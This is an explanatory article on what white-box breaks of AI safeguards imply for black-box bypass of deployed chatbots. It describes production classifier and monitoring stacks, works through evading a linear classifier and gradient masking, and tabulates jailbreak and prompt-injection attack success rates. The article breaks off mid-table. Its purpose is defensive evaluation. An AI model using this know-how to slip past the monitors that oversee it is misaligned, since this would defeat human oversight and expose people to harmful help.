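# What white-box breaks of AI safeguards say about black-box bypass of deployed systems

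## Safeguards, attackers and levels of access

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help, such as directions for making a weapon or working code for breaking into a computer. Companies that offer large language models (the programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, which answer a user's text with text) put several safeguards around each model. Some users try to get the harmful help anyway, and a successful attempt is called a bypass.

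Researchers also attack safeguards, mostly to learn whether they work, and often under much better conditions than a user has. Many have the model's weights on their own machines. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model responds to any input. These researchers can repeat an attack as often as their computers allow, without having an account closed after a failed try. Most published defences have failed against such attacks. Researchers disagree about how much a company can learn from that record about people who can only type into its product, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each kind of attacker can see and do.

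### What stands between a user and the model

A typical deployed system has four layers. A request first goes through an input classifier, a separate program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. If the request passes, it reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The last layer is account-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across a user's queries and can lead to throttling or a ban.

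*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built the two classifier layers in this form. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written statement of permitted and forbidden content, and they relied on the input classifier partly to catch attempts to fool the output classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an answer can look harmless alone but harmful beside the question that produced it, so they replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. Their first version used about 50% more compute than the old pair. The production version uses far less because it works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already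 computes as it writes. A second, separate classifier checks the exchange only when the probe's score passes a threshold, and the system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In a month's trial alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

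OpenAI uses a similar stack for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers first pick out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about safety, then places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. In higher-risk uses, classifiers that read Astra's activations can also pause an answer partway through while another check runs. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then apply stricter refusals to the account, restrict what it can do, or suspend or ban it.

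Anthropic has comparable measures. In its description of how it builds safeguards for Claude, Anthropic says it investigates patterns of violations across an account. It also says that when a classifier flags possible misuse, it can add instructions to the standing text that precedes the user's prompt, to steer the answer without blocking it. In a separate safeguards plan, Anthropic adds more powerful classifiers that run outside the live conversation and look for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) and attempts at them. Both companies also give some users a less restricted system. OpenAI, for example, does this for vetted security researchers or biologists.

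The user sees very little of this, only an answer, a refusal, or an answer that breaks off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the company's checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Users with ordinary access cannot see which stage blocked a request or how close it came to passing, and if Anthropic has steered an answer, the user may not know that any classifier fired.

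### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can see, can send and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) uses the same three categories and criticises research for often treating knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. The five-part description above is more useful for a deployed system, because a user may know a great deal about a safeguard's design and still learn almost nothing from each query.

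What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. A universal jailbreak, one reusable method that works across many harmful requests, is harder to achieve than a single leaked answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave their red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) eight dangerous questions. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate, so an attacker who needs correct instructions may get past the safeguard and still receive wrong ones. When the same team applied two attacks on the older classifiers to harmless graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

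An attacker's knowledge is what they have before sending anything to the system, such as the weights, the training data or a published description of the defence. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. They allow the defender some small secrets, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace them and no one can extract them by querying the system.

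Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. It may be a gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input moves the result fastest), a number, or just a yes or no.

The allowed inputs also differ. Research on images usually lets the attacker change each pixel only slightly, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. In a text attack on a chatbot, the attacker may send anything the product accepts, over many turns, as long as the answer is still the one they want.

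The last part is the budget, which covers computing power, queries, money, time and accounts. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) count computational effort among the things that define an attacker. Academic tests often leave the budget open on purpose. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a range of language-model defences. They assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. This is normal practice in security research, but it means that a high success rate in such a paper doesn't show how large a budget an attacker would need.

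The level of access depends on what the attacker knows and what feedback the attacker gets. With white-box access, the attacker has the full weights, can compute gradients and can read the internal states. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access into two cases. In the first, each query returns scores, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. In the second, each query returns only the final text or decision, so a safeguard gives label-only feedback, meaning flagged or not flagged. Grey-box access is anything between white-box and black-box, such as knowing the defence's design or having an interface for training the model further. Researchers differ on whether access to output probabilities counts as black-box or grey-box.

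An attacker has white-box access to a pipeline only if they have the weights of every model in it. Anthropic describes the cybersecurity classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model. Someone who stole only the model would still have to guess how the classifiers work.

OpenAI's testing of Astra involved different levels of access between black-box and white-box. The company gave outside red-teamers grey-box access through a special interface that reported blocking decisions at different stages of the stack. Much of the internal red-teaming also used the model's private reasoning and the written safeguard policies. OpenAI says this privileged access made jailbreaks easier to find than they would be from external responses alone.

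A researcher with white-box access and an ordinary user of a product like Astra are at opposite ends of the range of access, and they differ in every part of the threat model.

| | Academic attacker, white-box | Ordinary API user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that the defence fails on a benchmark | Get usable help with a particular task, often over several requests |
| Knowledge | Weights, architecture and the defence's design | Public documentation and whatever other users have shared |
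| Feedback | Gradients, internal states, exact scores | An answer, a refusal or an interruption |
| Allowed inputs | Whatever the test's rules permit, sometimes fed straight to one component | Whatever the product accepts, through every layer at once |
| Budget | Large computing power, no charge for a failed try | Fees, time and accounts; flagged queries may count against the account |

### One step against a linear classifier

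A very simple classifier shows what the weights are worth to an attacker. Suppose an input classifier turns each input into a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and computes

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Training has fixed the weights w and the offset b. The classifier flags the input when f(x) is above zero and lets it through otherwise. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. Here the attacker starts from an x that the classifier flags and looks for a small change δ that brings f(x + δ) down to zero or below.

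Since f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ. The change in score is w·δ whatever the starting point, and the gradient of f is simply w. Let each number in x move by at most ε. Each term wᵢδᵢ is then lowest when δᵢ is −ε for a positive weight and +ε for a negative one, so the best change is

δ = −ε · sign(w),

and it lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). No other change within the limit does better. If the limit is on the straight-line length of δ instead, the best direction is directly against w, and the shortest change that gets through has length f(x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

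A classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and bias b = −3 gives the input x = (2, 1, 1) a score of 4 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 2, so it flags x. The absolute weights add up to 5, so changing each input value by at most ε = 0.4 can lower the score by 2. The altered input (1.6, 1.4, 0.6) scores exactly zero and passes. An attacker who can read w can calculate this change in one line, without querying the classifier. The effect grows with the number of input values. With 10,000 values and weights of size 0.01, moving each value by 0.02 shifts the score by the same 2, which is part of why images, with their thousands of pixels, are so vulnerable.

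The same δ still works against an attacker's target when the attacker cannot see w, but the attacker has to search for it, and the number of queries this takes depends on the feedback. With score feedback, the attacker sends x, sees a score of 2, then changes the input and checks whether the score falls. With label-only feedback, the same query returns "flagged", as it would if the score were 200.

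In a real network, unlike the linear classifier, the gradient differs from point to point, so an attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the direction each time. Carlini and colleagues give two usual measures of robustness, the worst loss an attacker can cause within the limit and the average size of the smallest change that succeeds. Both can be calculated with a formula for the linear classifier, but for a deep network the exact values usually take too much computation. Testers therefore run the best attack they have, and when it fails they cannot tell whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak. Text is harder still, because a step of 0.4 lands between two words and the attacker has to go back to a real one. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods for language models unreliable for this sort of reason.

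The linear probe in Anthropic's production system has the form w·x + b, where x is the model's activations. A user can't set those activations directly and can only send words, from which the network computes them. Someone who learned the probe's w would know which way to move the activations, but would still need the model's weights, or a lot of trial and error, to find words that move them that way.

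### How the image defences fell

Most of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and bypassed all of them. Carlini and colleagues later pointed out that some of these methods failed even against an attacker who did not know a defence was there.

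A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven depended on making the gradient useless to the attacker. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The linear classifier illustrates the flaw. If it returns 1 when f(x) is above zero and 0 otherwise, with f hidden, the gradient of its output is zero almost everywhere, and the one-step attack has no direction to follow. But the boundary has not moved, so the same δ still works. Carlini and colleagues describe two ways around such a defence. An attacker can compute gradients of a different function, or send inputs and recover the gradients from the labels that come back. The second method requires no access to the weights.

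By 2020, researchers proposing new defences knew they were supposed to try adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against their particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry circumvented thirteen defences whose developers had tried such attacks. Nasr and colleagues circumvented twelve language-model defences in 2025.

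Carlini and colleagues note that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. A black-box bypass therefore proves that someone with the weights could also break the defence, while a white-box break leaves open whether a black-box attacker could. They do think that a defence which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. But that argument rests on the artificial limit on inputs, and a user without the weights faces a different limitation. In the linear case, w, b, x and the size of change allowed alone determine whether a successful δ exists, but whether a particular user finds it depends on feedback, budget and whether the product accepts the altered input.

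An estimate for a deployed system therefore has to state how likely users with black-box access are to bypass a defence that someone with white-box access has broken, for a given goal, with given resources and in a given time. The same white-box break may make one leaked answer within a year nearly certain but provide little evidence about whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak within a week.

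## Three positions on what a white-box break shows

Researchers disagree about what broken defences show. Some treat a white-box break as a warning that the deployed safeguard will fail too. Others think attacking a deployed system is a different problem, because real attackers have limited skill, money and patience, and the company can ban them. A newer view, from work on language models, is that attacks should not be sorted into "white-box" and "black-box", because whether an attack succeeds depends on feedback, effort and human skill.

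The same person can hold parts of several views. In his slides *2021 attacks that matter*, Carlini urged his colleagues to attack real systems. He listed limits that attackers of such systems may face, including not knowing the network's architecture or how images are processed before they reach it, and having only a limited number of queries. He had already co-written the best-known guide to white-box testing, and he later co-wrote both of the main papers that support the newer view.

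### A break as a warning

Kerckhoffs' principle is that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design. It dates from 1883 and concerned military ciphers, but the reasoning applies well beyond them. Designs leak because staff leave, companies publish papers and attackers learn from probing. Security engineers call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity", and a defender who does this may lose all protection at once if the design leaks. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even to black-box threat models.

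They illustrate the difference between good and bad secrets with two uses of randomness. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every query has a good secret, since an attacker who knows the distribution still can't predict the numbers. If the defence instead adds one fixed random vector to every output, the secret is bad because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed output.

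Model weights fall between a design and a key. A company can replace an encryption key in seconds, but replacing the weights of a large model takes another long training run. By Kerckhoffs' standard it is therefore unwise to depend on their secrecy, and a careful company would plan for a leak. While the weights stay secret, though, an attacker has to work without them. Even strong advocates of white-box testing don't all insist that the attacker have the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that any compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. Kerckhoffs' principle thus gives a firm reason to test against an attacker who knows how the safeguard works, and a weaker reason to assume that this attacker also has the weights.

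A second argument comes from engineering. Engineers test a crane with more than its rated load because they can't foresee everything that will happen to it in use. Carlini and colleagues make the same case for software. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will probably look perfect. An attacker, or a tester with gradients, searches for inputs that cause a failure. If a powerful attacker tries hard to make the system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by accident.

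The crane comparison works better when a safeguard passes a white-box test than when it fails one. A crane that collapses at ten times its rated load may still be safe to use, and an engineer can tell because load is measured in tonnes. Nobody has a comparable unit for how much more access a white-box attacker has than a user.

The containment argument is more exact. Let B be everything that a black-box attacker could do to a system within some budget, and let W be everything that a white-box attacker could do with the same budget. Someone who has the weights can ignore them and simply type, so B is contained in W. If P(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds, then

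max P(a) over B ≤ max P(a) over W.

If the best white-box attack works at most 1% of the time, no black-box attack can do better. One thorough white-box test therefore covers every weaker attacker, including kinds that nobody thought of.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the same logic to check published results. They call it "hardness inversion" when a paper reports that its defence holds up better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means that the tester's strong attack was badly run, for example because its search got stuck partway.

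Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, apply this reasoning to outside auditors, who at the time mostly had to judge commercial models through queries alone. They compare this to evaluating a program without reading or modifying its source code. They claim that a white-box audit finds more problems even in a system that the company will only ever offer as a black box.

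They give several reasons. Gradients make the search for bad inputs far more efficient, at least for images. Many black-box attacks are also indirect versions of white-box ones. Some attackers use a long series of queries to estimate the gradient, which an auditor with the weights could compute directly. Others build an attack on an open model and then try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were built on open models. White-box methods also find different failures, such as those triggered by apparent gibberish that a person would almost never think to type. And although a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, it can't rule out failures without further assumptions.

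These are good reasons for giving auditors the weights. Auditors want to find as many failures as possible while there is still time to fix them, including failures that no user would have found in ten years. But the same efficiency makes the audit a poor guide to how soon a user would find a failure. Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box methods compete with white-box ones on language models, and that some of the most effective attacks on these models come from people writing prompts, with or without the help of software.

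People who treat a break as a warning can also cite the record of past defences. Schwinn and colleagues write that later evaluations exposed most of the ad hoc defences of the past decade as flawed, and that research on language models risks repeating the pattern. A company that dismisses a break as unrealistic is relying on a kind of safeguard that has usually failed under closer testing. On this view, it doesn't matter how much effort the break took. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. But a tenfold difference in the number of attempts could matter a great deal to a company that counts failed attempts and closes accounts.

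### Deployment as a different contest

Gilmer and colleagues, from Google Brain and Princeton, asked which real attackers the research on adversarial examples protected against. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image at random, may change it only very slightly, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. They could not find a convincing example of a real product whose attackers had to make changes that no one could notice.

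Gilmer and colleagues' best-known case is the stop sign. Several papers had cited, as motivation, an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign that had fallen over. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall by accident, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing ones. They also describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and have to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The streamers crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture.

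Whether a safeguard is worth having depends in each case on what an attack costs the attacker and what else the attacker could do with the same money. A safeguard that a determined expert can defeat may still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy malware detectors that they know a motivated attacker could fool, in places where few attackers have much reason to try.

They also ask who moves first and whether each side can keep responding to the other. In most academic tests, the defender publishes a fixed defence that has to withstand every later attack. A company can update its defence in response to attacks. If an attacker's method doesn't depend on the details of the defender's model, it produces inputs of a recognisable kind, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. An attacker can escape this by adapting to each new version of the model, but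 has to redo the work each time.

However, realistic rules do not always favour the defender. Gilmer and colleagues give the attacker fewer resources and less information, but they also strengthen the attacker by removing the artificial limit on inputs, which a chatbot's users don't face either.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) combined three industry case studies with a review of recent adversarial machine-learning papers from the top security conferences. They report that actual attackers use simple tactics to subvert systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against the academic attacks. They want researchers to include an attack's cost in the threat model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about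 network intrusion detection software. Citing earlier work by Apruzzese, it finds no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to avoid detection. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and companies don't set up these systems to answer their queries.

That evidence shows only which methods attackers choose. Attackers who succeed with simple tactics have no reason to learn difficult ones, but they might if the simple tactics stopped working. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about gradients in another way. Its main attack uses gradients to pick out promising changes to a file and then tests a batch of them. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search but pick the changes at random. If so, gradients save the attacker work but are not necessary, and the dispute is about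 how much work they save.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 people who work on AI in industry, which Kathrin Grosse and colleagues conducted between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model itself and a way to submit inputs, the access that a white-box attack on its inputs requires. A larger share, 34.6%, described a system that gave outsiders the access a black-box attack requires. The researchers also asked how many queries the system allowed, and compared the answers with the smallest number that each of eleven published black-box attacks had needed.

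| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few companies set a limit in that range. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where the company allows a million, so it would still be feasible on roughly a quarter of these systems. The average company in this survey is also a poor model for a public chatbot. Many respondents worked on systems that outsiders can't query at all, and the researchers left out people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. Anyone can sign up for a chatbot and send it thousands of messages, so a chatbot is close to the "unlimited" row until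 the company closes the account.

Some writers conclude that most companies can leave the classifier as it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that a majority of real applications may have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks, because other design choices can reduce the risk with less loss of accuracy. This advice is easier to follow when the harm is modest and the company can undo it. An AI company can't take back instructions for a weapon the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, so even rare successful attacks matter for the most dangerous requests.

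### A proof that some prompt gets through

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues mathematically that no set of guardrails can ever be complete. *IEEE Security & Privacy* has published his proof. The steps of the proof show that it establishes less than the headline of a Help Net Security report about it suggests. That headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, makes the proof sound like strong support for treating every break as a warning.

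Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. He then takes a large number n and a forbidden prompt x, and considers the statement that every program outputting x is longer than n bits.

The statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and prints that prompt. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. If n is large enough,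 the whole program is far shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem he relies on doesn't establish this by itself. His reasoning follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and holds for statements about the length of programs, whereas a guardrail decides whether a prompt asks for harmful help. A guardrail that refuses every prompt can't verify the statement about program length either, yet no prompt can evade it. His conclusion is better supported by his other argument, that language is so ambiguous that people can hide a harmful request in a practically limitless number of ways, and a finite set of rules won't anticipate them all.

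*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run on a computer. The guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones, so a guardrail that refuses everything is sound but not complete. The paper shows that, for a broad class of definitions of "dangerous", no algorithm can be both, because such a guardrail would solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. A company could still block every dangerous program if it was willing to block some harmless ones too. The theorem doesn't settle the practical question of how many harmless requests a commercial product can refuse and still be viable.

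A proof that some prompt gets past every usable guardrail does not show how hard such a prompt is to find. If an attacker guesses at random and a share q of prompts work, the expected number of guesses is 1/q. That is about a thousand guesses if q is one in a thousand, and about a trillion if q is one in a trillion. The proof shows only that q is above zero. Real attackers do much better than random guessing, but experiments are needed to measure how much better.

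Vassilev writes that his proof gives attackers no attack method, and he recommends that companies keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update their guardrails against each one. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that the goal is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources." His advice fits best with the position that judges a safeguard by the resources needed to beat it, even though his result sounds like bad news for every safeguard.

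### Feedback, effort and human skill

For image models, white-box access and strong attacks usually went together, because simple programs that follow the gradient beat anything a person could do by hand. Nasr and colleagues point out that this was unusual. In most of computer security, people find the important attacks with help from software, and language models have brought machine learning back to that pattern. Automated attacks on these models are slow and need a lot of computation and tuning. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient-guided method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Human experts regularly do better by creative trial and error.

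In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why gradients help so much less with text than with images. Words, unlike pixels, don't change smoothly, and the attacker's goal is less clear. An attacker on an image classifier tries to maximize the classifier's error, while an attacker on a chatbot wants a harmful answer, which no formula defines. Researchers substitute a simpler goal, such as making the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, but the search remains so inefficient that Rando and colleagues call it close to random. Many successful attacks depend on role-play, persuasion or a long conversation, which are all hard to turn into a mathematical search.

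The evidence in both papers suggests that the white-box or black-box label is the wrong variable for judging a safeguard, though neither paper says so outright. Suppose a researcher has a model's weights but gets past the safeguard by typing prompts by hand for an afternoon. The break counts as white-box, but it didn't use the weights, and a user with the same skill could probably repeat it if the company's monitoring allowed that many tries. An attack that uses no weights but needs 256,000 queries, each returning a precise score, counts as black-box, yet an ordinary user could hardly copy it. To judge a safeguard from published results, a company would therefore need to know what the attacker learned from each try, how many tries the attack took and who carried it out.

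The labels also cover too many different things. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* noted in 2018 that papers often used a single term, such as "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" or "no-box", for several slightly different threat models. The problem has become worse since then. An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier could read the weights but couldn't change them. Rando and colleagues note that researchers now also let attackers train a language model further or remove parts of it, because the attacker only needs the harmful information and doesn't care whether the model still works well otherwise. Such a break matters a great deal to a company that plans to publish its weights. It is much weaker evidence about what people can do if they can only send prompts, although some researchers do use such tampering to predict other attacks.

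Access still matters because it changes both the feedback attackers get and the effort they need. Their skill is hard to measure. Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every defence they faced, but this was the collective result of more than 500 participants in a competition. A company can learn from it what a large crowd of motivated users can do, but not how likely a particular user is to succeed.

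Rando and colleagues raise two measurement problems that affect every position. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a useless one. Companies also update their systems without announcing it, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first. When a white-box paper reports a high success rate and a company reports a low one, these problems may explain part of the difference.

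### Where the containment argument fails

The inequality between black-box and white-box attackers is mathematically correct, but a company can rely on it only if the white-box test allowed everything that users can do, and tests often leave something out.

A white-box test that limits the inputs too tightly can miss a bypass that needs no white-box access. The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 2) and offset −3 gives the input (2, 1, 1) a score of 2 and flags it. Suppose the tester lets a white-box attacker change each value by at most 0.3. The attacker can then lower the score by at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, to 0.5, so the classifier still flags the input. Within that limit, the classifier is provably secure for this input, whatever the attacker knows. But a user who is free to lower the first value from 2 to 1 gets a score of zero and passes without seeing the weights.

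Testers of deployed language models can make this mistake in many ways. A test may use single messages, while the product accepts long conversations, uploaded files and the results of tools such as web search. Rando and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the things that successful attacks exploit, along with very long inputs that dilute the safeguards. Vassilev describes how retrieved documents can make a guardrail change its decision. If the white-box test left these inputs out, the users' set B isn't inside the tester's set W, and a pass doesn't cover the missing inputs. Testers can avoid this by testing everything the product accepts, and Carlini and colleagues ask that attackers get the full defence from end to end.

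The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. White-box access lets an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it, which Casper and colleagues count as an advantage. This helps in finding a fault, but a result for one component doesn't automatically hold for the whole system. Black-box testing has an advantage here. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that a black-box audit shows how the AI system behaves in practice, because the auditor queries the system itself. The result holds for the version the auditor queried, and an update can make it out of date.

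The inequality compares the best possible attacks, but experiments measure only the attacks that somebody ran. *Security-First AI* (2025) warns that a defence which is strong in a white-box setting may not be robust in a black-box one. This is reasonable as a warning about published test results, since a research team with gradients and two months may miss something that thousands of users with only a text box find in a week. It would be wrong as a claim about the best possible attacks on the same system with the same inputs, because it would contradict the containment argument.

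The converse of the containment argument fails for a different reason. A successful white-box attack is in W but may be outside B, in which case users can't carry it out. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that change a model's internal representations directly, which they value because some failures are easier to find that way. There may be no sentence that produces the same internal state. When a white-box attack produces ordinary text, that text is in both sets, and anyone can send it to the same system. Users lack only a way to discover the text, which they no longer need once someone publishes it.

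So the positions differ less over logic than over five questions of fact:

1. Did access to the weights do the breaking? If people could have broken the same defences through a text box, the published record says much more about users than if the attacks needed gradients or altered weights.
2. Do attacks built on one model work on another? Anyone can download an open model and attack it with full access. If the result also works on a closed product, hiding the product's weights protects it much less.
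3. What can an attacker find with queries alone, especially when a safeguard returns only "flagged" or "not flagged"?
4. Does monitoring make those queries too expensive? The case for treating deployment as a different contest depends heavily on bans and on how easily a banned user can come back.
5. How closed does a deployed system stay? Weights can leak, companies publish their designs, and users share what works, so an attacker who begins with black-box access may not be limited to it for long.

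## Which kinds of access broke the published defences

Academic defences for image classifiers fell largely because attackers held the weights. That is mostly not why defences for language models fell. Attackers have beaten well-known ones by sending text and reading what came back, so a company can't dismiss the published breaks just because it keeps its weights secret. However, what came back was often more than a user of a deployed product sees.

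### Image defences and hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defended image classifiers, using each network's weights and running between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the nine. The classifier defended by adversarial training, which means training on new attacks computed as the classifier learns, still labelled 47% of the altered images correctly.

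A white-box attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a defence gives the attacker no useful gradient even though the inputs that fool it still exist. The classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and offset −3 shows how this happens. It gives the input (2, 1, 1) a score f of 2 and flags it. Suppose the developer now converts the score into a confidence,

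p = 1 / (1 + e^(−50f)),

and flags an input when p is above one half. That happens exactly when f is above zero, so the classifier flags the same inputs as before. But the gradient of p is 50p(1 − p)w. At f = 2, e^(−100) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a computer rounds p to 1 and the gradient to zero. A program that follows the gradient of p never moves, and a careless tester would report that even an attacker with the weights fails every time.

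A user without the weights can do better by guessing. If each value can change by up to 0.7, there are eight ways to move all three by the full amount. The two that lower both the first and third values get through, because this takes 2.8 off the score and the second value can add back only 0.7. A user who tries the eight in random order, with only the flags as feedback, finds one that works on the third try on average. An attacker with the weights could have done it in one step by following f instead of p.

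Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found three causes of gradient masking in real defences. Some defences used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some put the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers used the weights to get around all three. They replaced the awkward operation with a smooth stand-in, averaged over many random draws, or rewrote the problem in different variables. But keeping the weights secret often does little to protect a model with masked gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that such models often stay vulnerable to attacks that use no gradients.

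Testers look for signs of masking, such as a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model can pass all five of the usual checks and still owe its apparent robustness to masking. Some developers don't run the checks. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation of that image defence was unreliable.

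Some language-model defences have a similar fault. Zloczower (2026) and three co-authors surveyed 15 defences meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model (training it further) on harmful examples. They found that these defences make the harmful behaviour harder to reach but do not remove it. To exploit this, an attacker needs the weights or a fine-tuning interface, and someone who can only type into a chatbot has neither.

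### Twelve language-model defences

The broadest evidence on language models comes from the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in October 2025. Only two of these, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly try to stop jailbreaks, so only the attacks on those two directly test whether users can get harmful help. The other ten try to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads. The instructions tell the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, such as sending private data to a stranger.

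The researchers used four kinds of attack and picked the most promising for each defence. The gradient attack needs the target model's weights. The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model on the scores of its proposed texts so that later ones score higher. The search attack has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with no training. For the fourth, the researchers held a public competition for human attackers.

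| Defence | How it works | Attack | Feedback to the automated attack | Success | Success of earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search, human | Agent's output | 99% | 28%, re-measured |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Search, human | Agent's output | 95% | 21%, re-measured |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning, gradient | Output probabilities and a harm score; weights for the gradient attack | 98%, 96% | – |
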